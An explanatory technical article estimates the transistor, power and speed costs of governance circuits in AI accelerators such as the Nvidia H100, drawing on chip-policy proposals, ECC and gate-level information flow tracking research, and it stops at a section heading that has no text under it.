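# Governance circuits in processors: whether they scale to billions of transistors and what they cost

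## What a governance circuit is and how its cost is counted

A governance circuit is logic inside a processor that checks, while the chip runs, whether a rule permits an operation, and blocks, limits or records the operation if it doesn't. The memory-management unit in ordinary processors has done a simple version of this for decades. It compares memory accesses with a table of permissions and stops one program from reading another's data. Researchers in AI governance want checking logic in accelerators, the chips that do most of the matrix arithmetic for AI models, so that a regulator, a treaty partner or the manufacturer could verify or limit what the chip's owner does with it. A large accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and a check that covers the whole chip costs far more than one confined to a small part of it.

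### Who proposes such hardware, and what the law would require

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which followed a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, argues for governing AI through chips. Chips are physical objects that come from a handful of companies, it argues, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms around the world. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would leave almost all other computing unaffected. The paper proposes hardware that reports how much computation a training run used, verifies which chips work together, proves where a chip is, or refuses to operate without a valid licence. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) counts twenty mechanisms of this general kind,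 many of which need no new circuit. A laboratory hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is investigating whether hardware can enforce governance constraints directly, and expects to release its first design profile in late 2026.

The nearest thing to a legal mandate is the US Chip Security Act, which would require much less. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that go abroad. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. A House committee advanced it in March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed agreed in early December 2026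 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill then, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

A chipmaker could probably comply with the Chip Security Act without adding any gates. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House, allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and counts on-site audits. It also rules out reading the act as an instruction to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The final wording may differ, although Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an earlier version would have had the government assess mechanisms that verify a chip's workload or switch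 the chip off. Huizenga's version keeps a milder study, in which Commerce would examine methods of preventing tampering and unauthorised use, including their cost and their effect on chip performance. Commerce would do this within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that.

Industry and legislators have argued only about whether chip tracking is feasible, which is not evidence about circuits that check individual operations. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said to him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing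 in writing and did not confirm the remark. At the end of November, it announced that some cloud companies outside the US must adopt its tracking software.

### What a circuit can check

A governance circuit takes input bits, represented as voltages, and bits it stored earlier, and computes one more bit that means "permit" or "refuse". It can enforce any rule that can be written as a function of those bits and computed within the time and space available. For example, it can control which code may read a word of data by comparing a tag, a few extra bits stored with the word, against the identity of the running code. It can also enforce a licence, because verifying a digital signature is a fixed sequence of arithmetic on a few hundred bits.

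A governance circuit can also count operations, and lawmakers have already set a threshold for that count. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. A counter that can reach 10²⁵ needs 84 bits. At twenty to thirty transistors for each stored bit, the storage takes about 1,700 to 2,500 transistors, a negligible number on a modern chip. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, so the hard part is adding up the counts from thousands of chips and making sure each count can be trusted.

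A governance circuit cannot detect harm directly. An accelerator that runs a biology model multiplies matrices of numbers, and the multiplications look alike whether the user wants a vaccine or a toxin. Whether the output is harmful depends partly on its meaning and partly on what a person later does with it, and no wire on the chip carries either. Someone could train a second model to give each output a harm score between 0 and 1, and a very small circuit could then block every output that scores above 0.9. The circuit would enforce that threshold exactly, but it would prevent harm only to the extent that the scores were accurate. It would also need some way to confirm that the right scoring model had run on the right output, which is harder than comparing two numbers.

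A circuit that blocks operations as they happen can enforce only rules whose violation can be detected at a specific step, such as "never read this block of memory." It can't enforce "delete this data eventually," because the owner could always comply later, though adding a deadline would make that rule checkable.

Proposals to put ethical rules into gates face these limits regardless of how many transistors they need. A gate cannot evaluate an instruction such as "do not injure people" until someone replaces it with a measurable stand-in, and stand-ins become outdated. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold is static while the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. If designers fix such a number in the gates, nobody can correct it after manufacture. If they keep it in rewritable memory, they must protect both the memory and whoever holds the key to it.

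### The parts of a chip and the kinds of overhead

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. A gate combines a few transistors to perform one logical operation. For example, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, uses four transistors. A flip-flop stores one bit inside the logic. A register holds one word, the unit of data that a processor handles at once, usually 64 bits. Caches hold copies of recently used data so that the processor doesn't have to wait for the much larger main memory outside the chip. Caches are made of SRAM, a dense form of storage that usually uses six transistors per bit. The processor's clock ticks a billion or more times a second. A pipeline splits the work on each instruction into stages that take one tick each, so that many instructions are in progress at the same time.

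Suppose a governance circuit has to confirm that two 64-bit numbers are equal before the processor may read from memory. It compares the numbers bit by bit and then combines the 64 results in pairs until one remains, which takes roughly a thousand transistors in about seven layers. If the signal passes through all the layers before the next clock tick, the program runs as fast as before. Otherwise, the designers can slow the clock for the whole processor, add a stage to the pipeline, or let the read go ahead and cancel it if the check fails. These choices add overhead of different kinds, so a claim of "5% overhead" means little unless it specifies what was measured.

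The most obvious quantities are transistor count and area. They are not interchangeable, because SRAM packs more transistors into a square millimetre than logic does, and wires take up area without adding transistors. Power is a separate quantity, because a transistor draws most of its energy when it switches, so a small circuit that works on every clock cycle can use more than a large one that is mostly idle. Data-centre chips tend to run close to a power limit, so using power for checking leaves less for arithmetic and makes run times longer.

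Memory overhead depends on granularity, the size of the unit that the circuit checks. One tag bit for every bit of data doubles the memory. Eight tag bits for every 64-bit word add 12.5%, four bits for every 16-byte block add about 3%, and one licence for the whole chip adds practically nothing. Tags also have to travel between memory and processor, where they compete with data for bandwidth. The amount of tag traffic depends on how often the required tags are already in a cache. Any of these overheads can increase run time, which is what the user notices, but none of them will if the designers find enough slack.

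### How the cost grows with the chip

Let a chip have N transistors. Some checking circuits have a fixed size, such as a unit that verifies one licence; call their total F. Other circuits grow with the thing they check. If a check adds a proportion p to the part it covers, and that part makes up a share s of the chip, it adds p·s·N transistors. Dividing the sum by N gives the transistor overhead:

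F/N + p·s

Take invented round numbers: 100 million transistors of fixed circuits, and a check that adds 10% to one fifth of the chip.

| Transistors in the chip | Fixed part, F/N | Proportional part, p·s | Overhead | Transistors added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 10% | 2% | 12% | 120 million |
| 10 billion | 1% | 2% | 3% | 300 million |
| 100 billion | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1 billion |
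| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 2% | 2.01% | 20.1 billion |

As a share of the chip, the fixed part of the overhead shrinks as chips grow, and the proportional part stays the same. A large transistor count is therefore no obstacle in itself. The overhead depends on how much of the chip a check has to cover and how much it adds there.

The rule holds only while its inputs remain correct. A circuit that inspects all data entering the chip counts as fixed today, but it may have to double in size if the next chip takes in twice as much data per second. A block that designers repeat in every core belongs in the proportional part, however small it is. The proportion p can also rise on a big chip, because signals travel further and need extra circuits. The formula covers only transistors, so a check that adds 0.1% to the transistor count may still slow a program badly if it has to fetch a tag from main memory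 at every step.

### How far to trust a cost figure

Published costs come from very different kinds of work. In rough order from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Where the figure comes from | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper estimate | A designer counts gates and memory bits by hand | Wiring, timing, power, software, and any part the designer forgot |
| Simulation | A software model of the processor runs test programs | Wiring, actual area and power, and whether signals arrive within one tick |
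| Synthesis | Design tools turn a hardware description into actual gates | Final wire lengths and the delay they add, power under real workloads, software |
| Test chip | Researchers have a few chips made and measure them | Wiring and power at full scale, manufacturing yield, customers' software |
| Mass-produced product | Customers run everyday programs on it | The separate area and power of one feature, which makers rarely publish |

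Wiring cost needs the closest checking on a large chip. A gate count leaves out wiring, so it can be the same for a circuit in one corner and a circuit connected to each of ten thousand arithmetic units. A signal can also take several clock ticks to cross a large die. The order of the table also depends on the question being asked. Synthesis alone doesn't run programs, so careful simulation is the better guide to run time. Many research designs report both synthesis and simulation results.

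Most of the measured figures come from hardware that engineers built for security or reliability. Designs for AI governance are near the top of the table, among the weaker kinds of evidence. Ansari, for example, classes on-chip counting of operations as a plausible mechanism without a working prototype. The borrowed figures are still useful because comparing two tags takes the same gates whatever the rule is for. Their security carries over less well, because memory protection usually serves the chip's owner, who has no reason to attack it, while a governance circuit may have to withstand an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time. O'Gara and colleagues treat resistance to physical tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem, and the cost of that protection must be added to the cost of the check.

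Applying a figure from one chip to another assumes that the check adds the same percentage to both. Synthesis of a small processor can supply p, and a breakdown of a large chip can supply s, but their product is still an estimate even when both inputs are sound. A small processor spends much of its area on fetching and decoding instructions for a single stream of work, while a graphics processor shares that circuitry among many arithmetic units. A check that adds 10% to the small processor may therefore add more or less to the graphics processor.

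## The transistor and power budget of the Nvidia H100

Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022 for data centres that train and run AI models. The chip has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. Its fastest version can draw 700 watts. These figures come from Nvidia's H100 white paper, which marks some of the specifications as preliminary.

The H100 divides its work among cores that Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each core has 128 units for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and four matrix units, which multiply small blocks of matrices. It also has a 256 KB register file and another 256 KB of fast memory, split between an L1 cache, the cache closest to the arithmetic units, and "shared memory", which programs manage directly. All the cores share a larger L2 cache. The H100 also has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in stacks of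 chips mounted beside the processor, which delivers about 3 terabytes a second.

The die's full design has 144 cores and 60 MB of L2 cache, according to Nvidia (2022), but the 700-watt H100 has only 132 working cores and 50 MB. Chipmakers commonly switch off a few parts so they can still sell a die with a small defect. The 80 billion transistor count covers the full design, so any estimate of a part's share has to include the disabled cores and cache.

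### How newer accelerators compare

The H100 is no longer close to the largest accelerator. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies, each about as big as the manufacturing equipment can print. AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, has 320 billion. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a smaller chip for running trained models.

| Chip | Transistors | HBM | HBM bandwidth | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
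| Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 80 GB | 3 TB/s | 700 W |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | over 140 billion | 216 GB | 7 TB/s | 750 W |
| AMD MI455X | 320 billion | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | probably over 2,000 W |
| Nvidia Rubin | 336 billion | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | about 1,800 or 2,300 W |

The last two power figures are less reliable than the rest. AMD has not disclosed the MI455X's power, so that figure is an estimate from ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026). The Rubin values, for two operating modes, come from a second-hand source, Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*.

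Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 but only 224 cores, so it has roughly 1.5 billion transistors per core, compared with 0.56 billion on the H100's full die. A checking block of fixed size in every core would therefore take up less than half as large a share of Rubin's transistors as of the H100's. With such a block, the proportion p in the cost formula falls whenever the number of transistors grows faster than the number of cores.

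### How many transistors the memory takes

On-chip memory is the easiest part of the budget to estimate, because its size is public. One megabyte (1,048,576 bytes) is about 8.4 million bits, which takes about 50 million transistors at six per bit. The 144 register files hold 256 KB each, for a total of 36 MB, and the 144 L1 caches with their shared memory hold another 36 MB.

| Memory | Enabled in the H100 | On the full die | Transistors, full die | Share of 80 billion |
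| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 cache | 50 MB | 60 MB | 3.0 billion | 3.8% |
| L1 and shared memory | 33 MB | 36 MB | 1.8 billion | 2.3% |
| Register files | 33 MB | 36 MB | 1.8 billion | 2.3% |
| Total | 116 MB | 132 MB | 6.6 billion | 8.3% |

The enabled memory uses 5.8 billion transistors, or 7.3%. The full-die figure of 8.3% is better to use, but it is still a minimum because it excludes error-checking bits, the address labels caches use to find data, and the circuits that select and read each row. It also excludes smaller memories, such as the L0 cache in each quarter of a core, which The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia’s “Hopper” GPU Architecture* mentions. Register files may also need more than six transistors per bit because several units read them at once. With all of this included, memory probably accounts for about a tenth of the chip's transistors.

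The same calculation gives a similar result for the newer Maia 200, whose 272 MB of SRAM would take 13.7 billion transistors, just under 10% of its total. The MI455X's 192 MB L2 cache would take about 3% of that chip's transistors, slightly less than the H100's L2 share.

### What the other 90% does

The arithmetic circuits are the next largest part that anyone can estimate from public figures. Nvidia keeps the design of its matrix units deliberately vague, according to The Next Platform, but the number of multipliers in them can be roughly estimated from their published speeds. At peak, the matrix units perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 17 times the rate of the 32-bit units. Since each core has 128 of the 32-bit units, its matrix units must complete about 2,000 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick, which implies roughly 290,000 multiply-add circuits on the full die.

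*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the area of arithmetic circuits on an older 45-nanometre process. A 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes 1,640 square micrometres, a 32-bit floating-point adder takes 4,184, and a plain 32-bit integer adder takes 137. A textbook integer adder needs 28 transistors per bit, which implies a density of about 6.5 transistors per square micrometre. At that density, a floating-point multiplier and adder together have about 38,000 transistors, and 290,000 such pairs have 11 billion. Using a smaller 16-bit adder would reduce the total to about 6 billion. The same method gives 1.4 billion transistors for the ordinary 32-bit units.

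| Part of the full die | Transistors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-chip memory with check bits | about 7.5 billion | 9% |
| 16-bit arithmetic in the matrix units | 6 to 11 billion | 7 to 14% |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | about 1.4 billion | 2% |
| Everything else | 60 to 65 billion | 75 to 81% |

These figures are calculated from published sizes and speeds, and the matrix-unit row could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Real matrix units save transistors by adding many products before rounding, but they use extra ones to handle several number formats. "Everything else" includes the 64-bit arithmetic, the flip-flops between pipeline stages, the logic that schedules instructions, the network between the cores and the L2 cache, the memory controllers and the links to other chips.

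The split gives s, the share of the chip that a governance circuit's check has to cover. For the H100, s is about a tenth for a check on stored data, similar for a check on the matrix arithmetic, and close to 1 for a check that follows every signal through every gate.

### Why shares of area and power are different

Because SRAM is denser than logic, the memory cells probably take less than 8.3% of the area, although the circuits around them add some back. Their share also changes with each manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* explains that AMD puts the chip's compute circuits on 2-nanometre dies, but puts its cache, internal network and input/output on 3-nanometre dies because they gain little from the densest process. Tag bits in such a chip's L2 cache would take up space on the older 3-nanometre dies.

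Power can't be read off from area either. In Dally's figures, the 32-bit floating-point adder is two and a half times as large as the 16-bit multiplier, yet it uses slightly less energy per operation, 0.9 picojoules against 1.1. (A picojoule, pJ, is a trillionth of a joule.)

### What it costs to compute and to move data

Moving data takes much more energy than computing with it. The best-known figures come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz, which Dally reproduces together with estimates for memories of different sizes:

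| Operation | Energy |
| --- | --- |
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 pJ |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory nearby (kilobytes) | 5 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a large memory on the chip (megabytes) | 50 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from main memory | 640 pJ |

The table's absolute values are out of date for the H100. At the table's 640 pJ per 32 bits for main memory, reading 3 terabytes a second would use 480 of the chip's 700 watts, so the H100's HBM must take less energy to read. The order of the entries is still a good guide, because a signal that travels further has to charge more wire.

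Comparing two 8-bit tags takes about as much energy as adding two 8-bit numbers. If the H100 compared tags once for every multiply-add at its peak speed, 500 trillion times a second, the comparisons would draw about 15 watts at the old process's 0.03 pJ each. Reading an 8-bit tag from a small nearby memory each time would draw about 600 watts, assuming an 8-bit read takes a quarter of the energy of a 32-bit read. Both numbers would be much smaller on the H100's process, but reading a tag would still take many times more energy than comparing it. A designer can reduce the number of reads by keeping the tag next to the data and reusing it whenever the matrix unit reuses the data.

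Fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its inputs also takes energy, which Dally puts at 30 pJ. For a single 16-bit multiply-add, which uses 1.5 pJ, that is an overhead of 2,000%. The arithmetic in a matrix instruction uses 110 pJ, so the overhead falls to 27%. (Dally gives 22%, which is instruction handling's share of the total energy.) The overhead is lower still for an 8-bit integer matrix instruction, whose arithmetic uses 160 pJ. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) repeats these figures.

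A check that uses 1 pJ per instruction would add about 3% to the energy of a single multiply-add but 0.7% to that of a matrix instruction, which suggests putting checks on matrix instructions. On a conventional processor, where Dally gives 250 pJ for one instruction, the same check would add only 0.4%. Percentage overheads measured on conventional processors may therefore be too low for a GPU that runs simple instructions, even if the checking circuit is identical.

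An Nvidia test chip stores a separate scale factor for each group of 16 to 64 numbers, which lets it do accurate arithmetic with only 4 bits per number. According to Dally, supporting these scale factors added 0.8% to the chip's energy use at one operating point. The chip is tiny, at 0.153 square millimetres, and a scale factor isn't a permission tag. But the result shows that a matrix unit can carry extra data for a group of numbers with little added energy if the group is large enough.

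### Error correction, a check that the H100 already makes

The H100 already checks much of the data it reads for flipped bits, which can occur when a stray particle strikes a memory cell. Nvidia protects the HBM, the L2 cache, the L1 caches and the register files with an error-correcting code (ECC) that stores extra bits with each word, so that the hardware can correct one flipped bit in the word or detect two.

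The usual code of this kind adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits. Seven of the check bits each record whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Every data bit belongs to a different combination of groups. When the processor reads the data, the circuit recalculates the seven results and compares them with the stored ones. If one data bit has flipped, the results differ for exactly the groups that contain it, so the circuit can identify the bit and flip it back.

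This takes at least seven check bits because the circuit has to distinguish 72 cases: no error, an error in one of the 64 data bits, or an error in one of the seven check bits. Six bits give only 64 patterns, while seven give 128. An eighth check bit records whether the whole word has an odd or even number of ones. One flipped bit changes whether that number is odd or even, but two flipped bits don't. So if some groups disagree with their check bits while the eighth bit still matches, two bits have flipped, and the circuit reports an error because it can't identify which two.

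The check bits are the largest overhead on the chip. With 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, they add 12.5% to the 6.6 billion transistors of SRAM, or about 830 million transistors, which is about 1% of the H100's total. Nvidia may use shorter words in some places, and these need proportionally more check bits. A word of 32 data bits needs 7, an overhead of 22%. If the register files used that code, the total would rise to about 1 billion transistors.

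The logic takes fewer transistors because it sits where data enters and leaves a memory, so many words share it. Computing the check bits for one word takes roughly 3,000 transistors, and checking and repairing a word takes perhaps 5,000. Every 32-bit unit may need three inputs per clock cycle, or about 28,000 64-bit words across the full die. Checking all of them at once would take about 140 million transistors. Computing check bits for the results would add some 30 million, bringing the total to about 0.2% of the chip's transistors.

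In main memory, the capacity and bandwidth that ECC uses depend on where the check bits are stored. "Inline" ECC stores them in normal memory. If the code adds 8 bits to every 64, an 80 GB chip loses about 9 GB of usable space. Reading the check bits also uses bandwidth. A 32-byte block of check bits covers 256 bytes of data, so a program that reads long stretches of memory causes about 12.5% more traffic. One that reads scattered 32-byte pieces could double its traffic, unless the check bits it needs are already in a cache. The H100 instead uses "sideband" ECC, which stores the check bits in a small separate region, so users keep the full 80 GB but pay for the extra memory cells when they buy the chip.

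Extra memory traffic is more likely to slow a GPU than the time the check takes. The check adds a few layers of gates to each read, but a core hides short delays well because it can keep up to 2,048 threads (separate streams of instructions) in progress and work on some while others wait for data. This doesn't help when the memory is already delivering data as fast as it can, because every byte of check data then displaces a byte of the program's own data.

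### Using ECC to estimate the cost of tags

Tag bits stored beside data take the same space as check bits, so the ECC calculation carries over directly:

| Tag size | SRAM transistors added | Share of the H100 | Extra HBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bit for every bit | 6.6 billion | 8.3% | 80 GB |
| 8 bits for every 64-bit word | 830 million | 1.0% | 10 GB |
| 4 bits for every 16 bytes | 210 million | 0.3% | 2.5 GB |

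These figures cover storage only. The extra memory is a larger problem than the transistors, because HBM is expensive and its capacity limits how large a model one chip can hold. Some designs need less extra memory because they store tags in spare ECC capacity.

ECC is a poor guide to the transistors and power that the rules themselves would need. A circuit can compute check bits from the data alone, but a permission tag holds information that the data doesn't contain, such as who may use it. The hardware therefore has to set the tag, carry it when the data moves, and decide what tag a result should have. ECC is also designed for accidental errors, and anyone who can write to memory can write a forbidden value with correct check bits.

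ECC shows that a very large chip can check data continuously and respond to errors. If a row of HBM produces errors, the H100 can replace it with a spare the next time it starts up.

### Turning lost speed into delay

A 5% loss of speed is easier to judge as a delay: how long would it take for normal progress in chips to make up the loss? If a check removes a fraction x of a chip's speed, the chip keeps 1 − x. If new chips are g times as fast each year, then after t years the checked chip has caught up with today's unchecked one when (1 − x) × gᵗ = 1. Solving for t gives

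t = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(g) years

Papers often report extra run time instead of lost speed. If a program takes 10% longer, its speed falls to 1/1.1 of what it was, so x is 9.1%.

The choice of g makes a large difference. Dally reports that single-chip performance for running AI models rose 5,000-fold in 12 years, or about 2.0 times a year. Much of that came from changes that can't continue for long. Dally attributes a factor of 32 to number formats, which shrank from 32 bits to 4, and another factor of 2 to skipping zeros. Without these two changes, performance would have grown about 1.4 times a year.

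Comparing two chips directly gives the same result. According to Nvidia, the H100 performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit matrix operations a second and Rubin performs 4,000 trillion. About four years separate the two, so 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin is 8.75 times as fast as the H100, which works out to a factor of 1.7 a year. The 1.4 rate is safer for most estimates because buyers get it without switching to less precise numbers.

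Progress is slower for data centres limited by power. Rubin seems to draw about three times as much power as the H100, so its 16-bit performance per watt rose by only 20 to 60% in those four years, or 5 to 12% a year. These estimates rely on Hashrate Index's second-hand power figures.

| Speed lost | Delay at g = 2.0 | Delay at g = 1.4 | Delay at g = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 months | 0.4 months | 1.3 months |
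| 5% | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 25 months | 87 months |

If every new generation carries the same check and loses the same percentage of speed to it, checked chips stay the same number of months behind unchecked ones rather than falling further behind. A buyer who doesn't want to wait can buy more chips. At a 5% loss of speed, about 105 checked chips do the work of 100 unchecked ones, provided the work divides well among them and the data centre has the power to run them.

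## Tracking every bit through every gate

The most thorough check in the research literature tracks every bit through every gate, so the share s of the chip it must cover is close to 1. Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up* and named it gate-level information flow tracking, or GLIFT. For each ordinary bit, the hardware stores a second bit that records whether untrusted data could have affected the first. If so, the first bit is called "tainted". The second bit can instead track secret data, to show where a secret has gone.

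Designs that tag whole words follow data from one instruction to the next, but they miss information that leaks through timing. Gate-level information flow tracking (GLIFT) catches these leaks because timing signals are also bits on wires at the gate level. A governance circuit could use GLIFT to check whether anything leaving the chip depends on a protected set of model weights. GLIFT only tracks information, so a separate circuit would have to block the output.

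### How a shadow gate works

GLIFT pairs each gate with a "shadow" gate that computes whether the output is tainted. The simplest shadow gate would taint the output whenever any input is tainted. This never misses a flow, but it also taints outputs that the tainted input can't affect. For example, if input a of an AND gate is an untainted 0, the output is 0 whatever input b is, so a tainted b has no effect on it.

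Let a_t be 1 if a is tainted, and b_t be 1 if b is tainted. The full truth table has 16 rows, which reduce to four cases:

| Tainted inputs | When the output is tainted |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | Never |
| Only b | When a is 1 |
| Only a | When b is 1 |
| Both | Always |

With · for AND and + for OR, the last three cases give

o_t = a·b_t·(not a_t) + b·a_t·(not b_t) + a_t·b_t

The two "not" conditions are unnecessary. They only matter when both inputs are tainted, and then the last term is already 1. Without them, the shadow logic is

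o_t = a·b_t + b·a_t + a_t·b_t

Suppose b comes from an attacker, so b_t is 1, while a is an untainted 0. The three terms are 0·1, b·0 and 0·1, so the output is untainted. If a changes to 1, the first term becomes 1 and the output is tainted.

This precision lets a chip recover from taint. A counter's next value depends on its current one, so the cautious rule would keep a tainted counter tainted forever. Under the exact rule, an untainted reset signal forces the counter to 0 and clears the taint.

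The formula needs three two-input AND gates and a three-input OR gate. An ordinary AND gate takes six transistors. Its shadow takes 18 if the designer builds it from NAND gates, or 12 as a single custom gate, so tracking makes the AND gate three to four times as large. Some gates need less, such as an inverter, whose output always depends on its input, so the taint passes straight through. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, needs only an OR gate as its shadow. Every flip-flop and every memory needs a second one of the same size.

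Nobody can work out the shadow of a whole processor from a truth table. The small prototype that Tiwari and colleagues built has 769 bits of internal state, so its table would have about 2⁷⁶⁹ rows. They added the shadows gate by gate instead. A circuit made this way never misses a flow, but it sometimes reports one that doesn't exist. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a = c·d and b = (not c)·d. Then a·b is always 0, because c can't be 1 and 0 at once. But if c is tainted and d is an untainted 1, the shadow gates taint a, b and then the output, because each shadow gate uses only its own gate's inputs.

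### Why branches and pointers taint everything

On an ordinary processor, a single branch on a tainted value taints the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. Every later address is then tainted too, because the processor computes each one from the last. The instructions at those addresses determine which registers change, so the taint spreads to all the registers and perhaps to all of memory.

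This is a real information flow, though most programmers would call it a false alarm. Later instructions run at different times depending on which way the branch went, and attackers have recovered secret keys from such differences.

Pointers, which are memory addresses that a program computes as it runs, cause a similar problem. If a program writes to a tainted address, any memory cell could have been the target. Even an unchanged cell carries information, because it shows that the address pointed somewhere else.

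Tiwari and colleagues avoided both problems by restricting what programs can do. Their processor has no conditional branches. It runs both sides of an "if", and a one-bit predicate controls whether each instruction's result replaces the old value. A tainted condition therefore taints only the registers that either side could change. Loops run a fixed number of times, which the programmer writes into the code. A program can read or write memory only at a fixed address or at a fixed address plus a loop counter.

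Some programs become much longer under these rules. The table shows how many instructions each program ran on the prototype and on the Nios II, a commercial processor from the chipmaker Altera.

| Program | Nios II | GLIFT prototype | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES encryption | 12,807 | 1,082,207 | 85 |
| Network state machine | 441 | 3,322 | 7.5 |
| Bubble sort | 20,621 | 30,358 | 1.5 |
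| MD5 hash | 1,226 | 1,431 | 1.2 |
| RSA encryption | 44,880 | 39,297 | 0.9 |

AES does badly because it looks up values in a 256-entry table at positions that depend on the data, so the prototype has to step through all 256 entries and keep one. The small differences further down mean little, since the team wrote the prototype's programs by hand and compiled the others from C.

Plain matrix multiplication would fit the restrictions well, because its loop lengths and addresses depend on the sizes of the matrices and not on the numbers in them. Models that choose which weights to use for each input would fit less well, because the addresses of those weights depend on the data.

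### What the prototype cost in area and speed

Tiwari and colleagues built their prototype, a 32-bit processor with 64 KB each of instruction and data memory, on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure. Adding the shadow logic increased the processor's area by 70%, to about 1,700 of the FPGA's logic cells, and lowered its top clock speed from 131 to 129 MHz. The shadow memories take additional space.

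The 70% increase in size is relative to the team's own processor without tracking, which was already about twice as large as the closest commercial equivalent, the economy version of the Nios II. The tracked processor is therefore more than three times as large as that version. The prototype matched the Nios II's speed of about 160 MHz when the team replaced one slow circuit, which shifts a word by any number of places, with a simpler one.

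The 70% figure doesn't apply to a custom chip like the H100. A logic cell in an FPGA can compute any function of several inputs, so the AND gate's shadow may fit into one cell even though it needs two or three times as many transistors as the gate itself. Li, Kashyap and colleagues (2014) synthesised a more complex processor for a 90-nanometre process in *Sapper*. With GLIFT, its logic, excluding memory, took 7.6 times the original area. The two processors also differ in design, so the FPGA explains only part of the gap.

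### Fewer false alarms and more security levels

Designers can remove the false alarms that gate-by-gate construction causes by using exact shadow logic, but this takes much more hardware and power. *Gate-Level Information Flow Tracking for Security Lattices* (Hu, Mu and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods on 12 test circuits. On average, the exact version had 3.65 times the area, 3.43 times the power and 1.74 times the delay of the gate-by-gate version. In one small circuit, the gate-by-gate version reported nonexistent flows to one of the outputs for only about 6% of a million random inputs.

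Many policies need more than two labels. A chip might have to distinguish public data, licensed data and secret data, for example. On 15 circuits, including the shadow logic and the original design, Hu and colleagues found these increases over two-level tracking:

| Security levels | Area | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three, in order | 2.74 times | 1.53 times |
| Four, in order | 3.47 times | 1.62 times |
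| Four, with the middle two unranked | 3.89 times | 1.95 times |

These overheads multiply the resources that two-level GLIFT needs, which are already several times those of the plain circuit. Hu and colleagues think systems with strict security needs should accept the overhead, but suggest adding run-time tracking only to the security-critical parts of a design.

### Sapper: checks that the compiler inserts

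Sapper, a hardware description language that Li and colleagues designed, keeps run-time checks in the finished chip with much less overhead. Engineers describe a processor in Sapper much as they would in Verilog, a standard hardware description language. The compiler analyses the description and inserts tracking and checking logic where information could flow against the policy. It tags whole registers and memory words rather than single bits. If an operation would break the policy at run time, the hardware replaces it with a safe one.

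Li and colleagues tested Sapper on the processor they had used to measure GLIFT, which has a five-stage pipeline, a cache and a floating-point unit. With Sapper, the logic took up 1.04 times its original area, compared with 7.6 times with GLIFT and 2 times with Caisson, an earlier language that duplicates registers for each security level. Storing the tags added another 3%, about what one bit per 32-bit word would take. Sapper did not reduce performance, and using four security levels instead of two added only 3% more overhead.

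Sapper shifted some of the work to the engineers. The checks it inserts interfere with a design that leaks information, causing it to malfunction. The team spent about five times as long debugging the processor as writing it. The team also split the cache between the two security levels, which leaves less for each.

### Why the checking moved to design time

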